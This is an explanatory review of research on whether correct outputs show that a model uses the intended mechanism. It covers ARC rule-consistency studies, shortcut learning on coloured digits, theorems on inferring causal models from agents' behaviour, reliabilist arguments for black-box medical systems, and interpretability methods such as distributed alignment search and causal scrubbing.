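Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models produced the right grid 63–89% of the time. The researchers also gave each model five other tasks that use the same rule:

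- write the rule as a program
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- invent a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output grid to an input grid

The models passed all five on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote for the study, the share fell to 1–8%.

Part of the gap comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 33% of the time. Every model did better than this kind of calculation predicts, since a puzzle that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the others. The study doesn't measure how often people pass all five tasks, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

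PotARCin reports that models often contradict rules they have written correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is to be expected here, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. It is still notable that a model can write a correct program for a rule and then fail another task that uses the same rule. Each task ran in a fresh conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time, or inferred the right one and made a mistake applying it. PotARCin infers competence from failures and can't separate these explanations.

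In a follow-up test, GPT-5.4's errors looked more like unreliability than a fixed wrong rule. The team took 20 puzzles on which the model had passed all five tasks and tried ten new versions of the tasks for each. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles, but its average pass rate across the versions was 70%.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found a similar pattern in models with public weights. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a rule it can apply reliably.

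Newer models do much better, though. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of the individual grids, while Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the previous generation, solved 10.5%. More examples help too. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, that rose to 58%. We would expect this if three examples often fit several rules and further examples eliminate most of the unintended ones.

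They also examined Qwen3.5-27B's activations. In the later layers, puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tend to produce similar activations. A puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation in up to 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely reduced this. The model seems to represent operations in a fairly general way, but without interventions the researchers can't tell whether it uses those representations to solve the puzzles.

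Accuracy on new puzzles has improved, and changes to the data format have fixed part of the orbit failure. It's less clear whether unintended rules have become rarer. PotARCin doesn't classify the rules that models state, so its results for GPT-5.4 aren't comparable with the 27% for o3. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and the gaps may well be smaller for those.

### How common is this, and when does it do harm?

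None of these studies supports a general rate at which models reach right answers by the wrong mechanism. The ConceptARC estimate is 19–27% of a model's correct answers. In the arithmetic study, heuristics explain most of the correct answers. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined. But several of these studies use tasks with a known intended mechanism, such as gravity or addition, because a mismatch is then easy to recognise. Most tasks people give a language model have no such known mechanism, so we can't assume the figures apply to them. The findings still make it hard to argue that a good test score usually shows how a model works.

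An unintended mechanism can also be as good as the intended one, or better. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape by picking the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule doesn't use depth, but it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks that seemed to fit ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than those that seemed to compute forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

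The harm depends on whether the model will be used on cases where the two mechanisms give different answers. The skin-lesion network certainly will be, since new patients arrive without ink. The orbit networks use an ellipse, which is exactly right for a single planet going round a fixed sun but would be wrong if a second heavy planet pulled on the first. Neither team's simulations included such a pull, so no test on those simulations could have revealed the difference.

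## Can testing outputs ever be enough?

The orbit simulations lacked the cases that would distinguish an ellipse from Newton's law. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that such gaps set a minimum error that more data from the same source cannot remove. The paper also measures the effect in networks that read coloured digits.

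### An error that more data can't remove

Each image in their experiment contains three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1.

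Every digit also has a colour between green and red. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small digits are close to green. A network can therefore get every label right from the shapes, as intended, or from the colours alone.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, on up to 60,000 of these images. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited single digits by recolouring them or swapping them for digits of the other size, and the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits. The colour rule's answers differ from the shape rule's equally often, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned the colour rule.

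Better training on the same images wouldn't have fixed this. The training images and their labels would be the same whether the true labels followed the shape rule or the colour rule, so a learner would end up with the same network either way. On the 26% of edits where the rules disagree, any output is wrong under at least one rule. The network's error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 26%, so under one of them it is wrong on at least 13% of the edits.

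The general theorem has the same proof. For any learner and any amount of data,

$$\max_{P^*}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat P, P^*)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{P,\,P'} R(P, P').$$

$R$ is the share of interventions on which two causal models disagree, $\hat P$ is the model the learner chooses, and $P^*$ is the true one. $P^*$, $P$ and $P'$ range over all the models that fit the data perfectly. The right-hand side depends only on which combinations of values the data contain, so the number of examples doesn't appear in it. A larger sample will include combinations that were missing by chance, but not those that never occur in the source, such as a large green digit here. If two models that fit the data give different answers on combinations that never occur, the minimum error stays above zero.

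Adding the missing combinations to the data removes the problem. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

None of this counts against output tests in general. The 26% figure came from an output test, and a tester who thought of recolouring a few digits would have found the problem without inspecting the network's internals. The theorem applies to test data drawn from the same source as the training data, which researchers usually use to measure held-out accuracy.

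### Choosing inputs on which hypotheses disagree

The difficulty is knowing which inputs to try. Khanzadeh and colleagues automate the choice with a method they call interventional separation selection:

1. Start with every causal model in a stated class that fits the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention for which two of these candidates predict different outputs.
3. Carry out that intervention on the real network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
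4. Repeat until no intervention within a set cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

Suppose the true model is among the initial candidates. It always predicts the observed output, so the method never discards it. When the method stops, the remaining candidates, including the true model, agree on every intervention within the cost limit. They therefore all predict the network's output correctly on those interventions, including the ones nobody carried out. The auditor can check the stopping condition by comparing the remaining candidates with one another, without knowing which is true.

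To test this, the researchers built networks in which a separate sub-network reads each of three digits and ends in a single unit that estimates whether that digit is large. A router uses the pointer digit's unit to decide which of the other two units to pass to the output. The candidate networks all share this layout but differ in how each unit responds to shape and colour.

For the 15 networks that had this layout, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before it could issue a certificate. Each certificate states that the surviving models predict the network's output probability to within 0.05. The researchers checked every certificate against every permitted edit. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and all the certificates for those images held. For the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

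Each certificate covers only edits to one image, up to a set size. The size of a recolouring is the change in colour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a swap has size 1. The limit behind the 13.6 figure was 0.5, so those certificates cover moderate changes of colour but no change of shape. The search can also require much more computation in larger problems. Deciding whether any intervention within a size limit separates two candidates is NP-complete, so no known polynomial-time method works in every case. And if outputs are yes or no and the candidates fall into 1,000 groups that behave differently, no method can guarantee finding the right group in fewer than ten interventions, because nine yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 512 groups.

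The bigger weakness is the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. The researchers built three more networks in which the router reads the pointer through a separate path, and the unit that should signal to the router whether the pointer is large has no effect.

When the auditor could edit only the images, the certificates for these networks were correct, because the candidates can express the right outputs even though they describe the wrong mechanism. The researchers then also allowed interventions on the pointer's unit. All the candidates predict the same effect from setting this unit. The method tests only points on which candidates disagree, so it never tests this prediction, which is wrong because the true effect is zero. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of these runs ended in a false certificate, without any warning.

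Checking twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. If a certificate is wrong on a share $\rho$ of interventions, it takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks to catch it with probability $1-\beta$. For example, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a certificate that is wrong on 1% of interventions.

If only outputs matter, the idle unit is harmless, and edits to the images were enough to certify the outputs. But those edits were useless to someone who required the network to use that unit.

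### Two models, opposite treatments

An auditor can't always test a system in the new situation in advance, and may have only a record of its past decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much can be inferred from such a record. They assume that an AI system makes the decision its internal model predicts will turn out best, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the system was observed. They make no assumption about how the system stores the model.

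In their example, the system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows the results of the equations for two possible internal models, where "recovers" means the outcome the system tries to bring about. Each pair lists the result under treatment 0, then treatment 1.

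| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug (both models) | Recovers with the drug, model A | Recovers with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | healthy | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
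| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Without the drug, the two models give the same result for every patient, and treatment 1 is better under both. With the drug, treatment 1 is still better under model A, but treatment 0 is better under model B. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is never healthy without the drug. So even an unlimited record of patients without the drug can't show which model the system uses.

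The record narrows the possible recovery rates a little. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and the drug changes nothing for them. Under treatment 1 they all recover. The other 60% might or might not recover, so the recovery rate with the drug is between 40% and 100%. Under treatment 0, the same reasoning gives a range from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in a case like this one, an observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision.

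That condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the old data. Suppose more than two-thirds of the patients had naturally healthy blood pressure, and these patients recovered at the same rates as before. Treatment 1 would then cure more than two-thirds of all patients even in the worst case, and treatment 0 would cure fewer than two-thirds even in the best case. An observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1.

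In this example, the hospital can easily test the system by giving it made-up patients who take the drug and seeing what it recommends. This works for a change that someone has thought of, but is less helpful for unforeseen ones.

### What an agent must know to do well everywhere

Behaviour can also be evidence that an agent has learned causal structure. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well across a very large family of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model of how its environment works.

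An agent's regret is the gap between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of its own policy. Regret is measured under changes to the agent's environment, which include setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a constant, flipping it, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's regret is zero under all these changes, its decisions alone determine the true causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

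The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a tester tells the agent that the environment has changed in way A with probability $p$ and in way B otherwise. Decision 1 is better by an amount $a$ under A, and decision 2 is better by $b$ under B. An optimal agent switches between the two decisions when $pa = (1-p)b$. If it switches at $p = 0.25$, then $a$ must be three times $b$. Each switching point gives the tester one such ratio. Because the tester knows the utility function, enough of these ratios reveal both the model's probabilities and which variables cause which.

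Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't learn the new ward's patterns by trial and error. To judge patients' risks well in every ward like this, a doctor or a medical AI must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

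The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent does well under changes to all the relevant variables in its environment, including ones it can't observe.
- It knows what has changed.
- Its decision doesn't alter the environmental variables that determine its utility. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, but treating one doesn't.
- Some change to the environment alters the best decision.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a causal link has no effect on expected utility.

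Requiring that the agent know what has changed doesn't weaken the result much, because an agent that succeeds without this information could also succeed when given it. Requiring success under all the changes is a much stronger condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The agent sees the whole state of the environment, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. A tester can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another,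 with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.24 if the agent can handle 11-step goals and about 0.07 if it can handle 101-step goals. The tester gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals and noting which one it pursues.

The bound gives no useful information about agents that handle only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues show that a better proof wouldn't change this, because such an agent can be perfect at bringing about the right next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the extraction worked better than the theorem guarantees. The agents always failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate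 on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The 2025 model is also not a full causal model. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which causes the other. Doing well after the environment changes therefore requires more causal knowledge than doing well at many goals in an unchanged environment.

These theorems don't contradict Khanzadeh and colleagues. Outputs that are correct in every changed environment determine the causal model, which correct outputs in one environment can't do. But a tester who could check every change wouldn't need a theorem to predict the agent's behaviour, because the tests would already cover it. In practice, people check a few changes and hope the rest are similar.

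The proofs show that a causal model can be extracted from a robust agent's decisions, not that the agent contains one in the sense that a network contains a unit for $x + y$. The extraction uses only the decisions, so two agents that make the same decisions give the same model, whatever happens inside them. A large enough table of best decisions, like Block's list of conversations, would also count as robust. A tester could reconstruct from it which disease causes which symptom, although no entry in the table plays the role of a disease. Richens and Everitt accordingly describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and Richens and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

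The recovered model may also differ from the specification. The model describes the environment, so it can be compared with a specification of cause and effect in the world. If that specification is wrong, an agent with low regret must have learned something different. But if the specification is an algorithm, we can't tell from a network's decisions whether the network follows it, because different algorithms can lead to the same decisions in every environment.

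*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a claim about internal parts. They report that work since 2024 has extended that year's theorem to agents whose actions change the environment, and they drop the condition that the agent knows what has changed. Suppose two buildings have an identical-looking fork in a corridor, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that nearly always takes the best route in both must have something different in its memory when it reaches the fork, because it sees the same thing there in each building.

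This establishes a fact about the agent's internal state that must affect its actions. But the difference could take any form, from a map of the building to a count of the doors passed so far. Yamin and colleagues add a second theorem on when someone can decode the environment's local rules from the memory. It requires the memory to hold enough information to predict the results of a wide range of extra goals, which good performance on the original goals doesn't guarantee.

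### Relying on a good record

People often rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades with little idea why it works. In both cases the evidence was that patients got better.

Explanations have been less reliable in medicine than one might hope. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong, after many women had undergone more drastic surgery than they needed. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The organisers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing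 lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't.

If a plausible mechanism can mislead this badly, it seems wrong to reject a more accurate diagnostic system just because nobody can explain it. Missed diagnoses also harm people. On this view, regulators should ask for careful trials on the exact task the system will perform and limit its use to that task.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the philosophical version of this argument. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Medical staff can trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses on these grounds without following its calculations. There are four kinds of evidence for reliability:

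- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether results depend on arbitrary features of the model
- the system's history of successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

This is more demanding than a good test score, because checking for arbitrary features already means varying the model or its inputs.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside an algorithm doesn't settle whether to trust it. Researchers often explain an opaque algorithm with a second one, which produces something like a heat map or a decision tree. But people then need a reason to believe that the second algorithm describes the first correctly. If they must explain the second, they need a third, and so on. At some point they have to trust an algorithm because it is reliable, so they might as well trust the original for that reason.

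This regress is a serious problem for heat maps but less of one for interchange interventions, which are measurements on the network itself and need no second algorithm to interpret them. The problem partly returns when researchers use a learned mapping to choose which activations to overwrite.

Durán and Jongsma list transparency as a further kind of evidence for reliability. In one passage they call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it. They also note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A track record is therefore evidence about a system in a particular setting, as the theorems about observational data would lead one to expect.

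A well-known pneumonia case shows how easily the setting can change. A neural network predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than average. This was accurate under normal care, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma might have died because they would no longer have received the treatment that kept them safe. Defenders of opaque systems can reply that nobody had validated the network for that use, and that a trial would have exposed the problem. That seems correct, but someone first has to notice that deciding who needs intensive care is a different task from predicting deaths.

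The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect. Aspirin's record covers a huge variety of patients, and the drug stays the same from year to year. Developers often retrain networks, and because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, we can't assume that the old network's record applies to the retrained one.

Rare failures take many tests to find, even when nothing changes. By the formula for random checks above, a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests, and catching one that occurs once in a million uses takes about three million. Testing on this scale is manageable for a system that reads scans, because each error does limited harm and doctors can check the results later. It is less reassuring when a single failure would be a disaster.

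In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position that fits this evidence well. He argues that opacity in medical systems is a problem to the extent that it threatens the systems' ability to generalise and the quality of the decisions doctors and machines make together. If trials can secure both, little more needs to be required of the system.

Even a trustworthy result may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another, equally cautious, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the reliabilist case compelling, but they still see reasons for fear and point out this gap between believing a result and acting on it. The gap adds little to the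 case for matching a causal model, since a doctor with a fully transparent algorithm would face the same choice.

### Checking every possible input

Output tests settle how a system behaves if they cover every input it can receive. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers ran all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. This average is exact because the tests covered every input, and no distribution shift can change which inputs a given network gets right.

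Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. The researchers could feasibly test every case only for inputs of up to four numbers. With ten numbers, there would be about $10^{18}$ possible inputs. A language model that accepts long documents has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

A proof about a network's outputs can cover every input without running each one, and knowing the network's mechanism helps in writing such a proof. Gross and colleagues found that their networks' attention step, which decides how much weight each number gets, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

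This explanation allows shortcuts in the proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers could show that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Checking only those simpler sequences takes much less computation. Other proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case for them.

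| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its main paths and check simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention treats small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee weakens much more. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a test of an explanation, whatever method produced it. An accurate explanation should give a tight guarantee, and a simple one should give a short proof.

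The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The small errors this introduces tend to cancel in practice, but unless researchers can explain why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The assumed errors then build up from one component to the next, so much that some of the short proofs guaranteed almost zero accuracy for nearly perfect networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors don't build up. Their networks have a single layer and lack several standard components, so it's unclear whether the method would work on current language models.

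A guarantee of average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. An accuracy of at least 95.3% still allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a safety case might need a guarantee for every input in some critical range. Both kinds of guarantee require a definition of a correct output that is precise enough for a computer to check. Such a definition is easy to write for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a harmless answer to a medical question.

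## How is the internal match tested?

Alpaca is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA, trained to follow instructions. It can follow an instruction to say yes if a price lies between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested how Alpaca does this, using most of the steps of a full test.

### Specifications, inputs and pairs

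The first step is to write the specification. Wu and colleagues wrote four, each of which gives the right answer for every price:

- **Lower limit:** one variable records whether the price is above the lower limit.
- **Both limits:** a second variable also records whether the price is below the upper limit.
- **Midpoint:** one variable holds the midpoint between the limits, and the final step compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
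- **Range:** one variable holds the two limits, and the final step checks the price against them.

The lower-limit specification is a simplified version of the one with both limits, so Alpaca could match both specifications. The midpoint and range specifications describe different procedures.

Next, the researchers need inputs that the model answers correctly. If its ordinary answer is wrong, a swap may fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. Wu and colleagues used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors on others. Even on the ranges they kept, its accuracy was only 85%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) are stricter. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, they discard any example where the model gets the base or the source wrong.

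When errors are discarded, the test no longer covers how the model makes them. Wu and colleagues checked this separately on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. IIA for the specification with both limits still reached 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca often uses the same mechanism when it fails.

The hypotheses must also predict different answers for the chosen base–source pairs. Suppose the base has a price of $5 with limits of $2 and $7, and the source has a price of $3 with limits of $4 and $9. If the swapped activations record whether the price is above the lower limit, the base answer should change from yes to no. If they record the range, the answer should stay yes, because $5 is also between $4 and $9. The midpoint specification also predicts yes, so distinguishing it from the range specification requires a pair with ranges of different widths.

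Mueller and colleagues build such pairs deliberately. Their specification for multiple-choice questions has two steps, finding the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D, the fourth, while the source question has options Q to T and the answer is R, the second. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce B, replacing its letter should produce R, and a replacement that has no effect leaves D.

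### Learning the mapping with DAS

The researchers then have to find the part of the network that plays each variable's role. In early studies, they tested groups of neurons one at a time, and the Stanford AI Lab points out that they could miss structure by testing the wrong groups.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. This network also computes logical AND, with different weights from the earlier one:

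$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the specification requires "true" after $h_1$ is copied from the source. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate the activations back by 20°, the first coordinate is $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate by 20° again, we get $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true" as required. With this mapping, IIA is 100%. The earlier test failed because we looked at single units.

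In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen place.
2. Rotate both with a matrix $R$.
3. Replace a few coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the network's run on the base, and let everything downstream run as usual.
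5. Compare the output with the one the specification predicts, and adjust $R$ to make the predicted output more likely.

Steps 2 to 4 replace the base's activations with

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to be swapped and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{h \leftarrow h^*}(b),\; H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

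where CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to the specification's output. The network's own weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of objective but changes the weights.

Each variable gets its own group, as in any mapping, and here each group is a block of coordinates. The leftover block holds activity that shouldn't affect behaviour, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

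DAS can do much better than methods based on single neurons. When the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the two-step algorithm, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60.

In DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca has 4,096 at each position in the text, so trying every number would take too long. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation. In the matches it found, each variable took up only 5–10% of the coordinates.

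### Chance, controls and held-out inputs

An IIA score means little without a baseline, as the first AND network showed. Wu and colleagues estimated the baseline by replacing the learned rotation with a random one.

| Specification for Alpaca | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
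| Range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answers only 85% of the prompts correctly, while the specifications are always correct, so 0.86 is about the highest score to expect. A score can slightly exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The results clearly favour the two specifications that check the limits.

DAS might also find a rotation that works by chance, because it searches through so many. To test for this, Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to a LLaMA network with random weights. IIA reached 69% in some places, but always giving the most common answer would score 66%.

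The researchers then tested the learned mappings on new inputs. They trained one mapping for Alpaca on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it unchanged to prompts with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first set and 0.95 on the second. A mapping for both limits scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". For the random network, IIA fell to zero in all these checks. Testing on held-out inputs is therefore a much better safeguard than a high score on the training inputs.

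Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a matched part contains. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that part and found a smaller piece that recorded the first word itself, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that BERT had stored the two words there, not the relation between them. The same check scored about 0.5 in the network that compares pairs of objects, so that network seems to store whether two objects match without storing which objects they are.

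### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test whether a change inside the network has the predicted effect. A hypothesis also implies that many other changes should have no effect. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests these implications.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network's internal structure by replacing as many activations as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measuring how much of the network's performance remains. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends only on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. They can replace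 any part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random input.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, the model scored 84–88% when testing the less detailed hypotheses. It scored 72% when testing the most detailed one, which involved combining activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

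They also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "A", the model predicts "B". A simple account of this mechanism kept only 35% of the model's performance. A revised account, which let the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information, kept 86%.

The 2025 framework from Geiger and colleagues describes causal scrubbing and DAS in the same mathematical terms, but the two tests can disagree. Erik Jenner and co-authors compare them in a post, using the example of a hypothesis that every part of the network matters and stores everything it receives. This hypothesis explains nothing, and interchange interventions reject it, but causal scrubbing accepts it because the hypothesis permits no replacements. Causal scrubbing also mixes more inputs in a single run, so it can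 expose some errors that interchange interventions miss. Both methods compare only the final output, so they may accept a hypothesis with imaginary steps that don't affect that output.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and would rather judge methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several toy models. The two positions are compatible, but neither establishes how faithful an explanation has to be for a particular use.

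### What a middling score can hide

A score such as 0.78 could mean either that the match is slightly unreliable on every input or that it is nearly perfect on some inputs and fails on others.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs to find out. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the model gets right.
2. Find a candidate mapping, for instance with DAS.
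3. Try swaps between every two inputs and link those for which the swaps work in both directions. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

This method also uses the inputs on which swaps fail, as clues to what the specification lacks, whereas the 2021 search looked only for BERT examples on which every swap works.

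Li and colleagues first tried it on a logic task. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, to read six tokens and compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3.$$

Here $o_1$ means the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ means the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ means the second and fourth are the same. The model reached 99.7% accuracy.

The researchers started with a specification that had no intermediate variables, only the output $o_5$. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match at the final position in the text, as expected for the output. They also found an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

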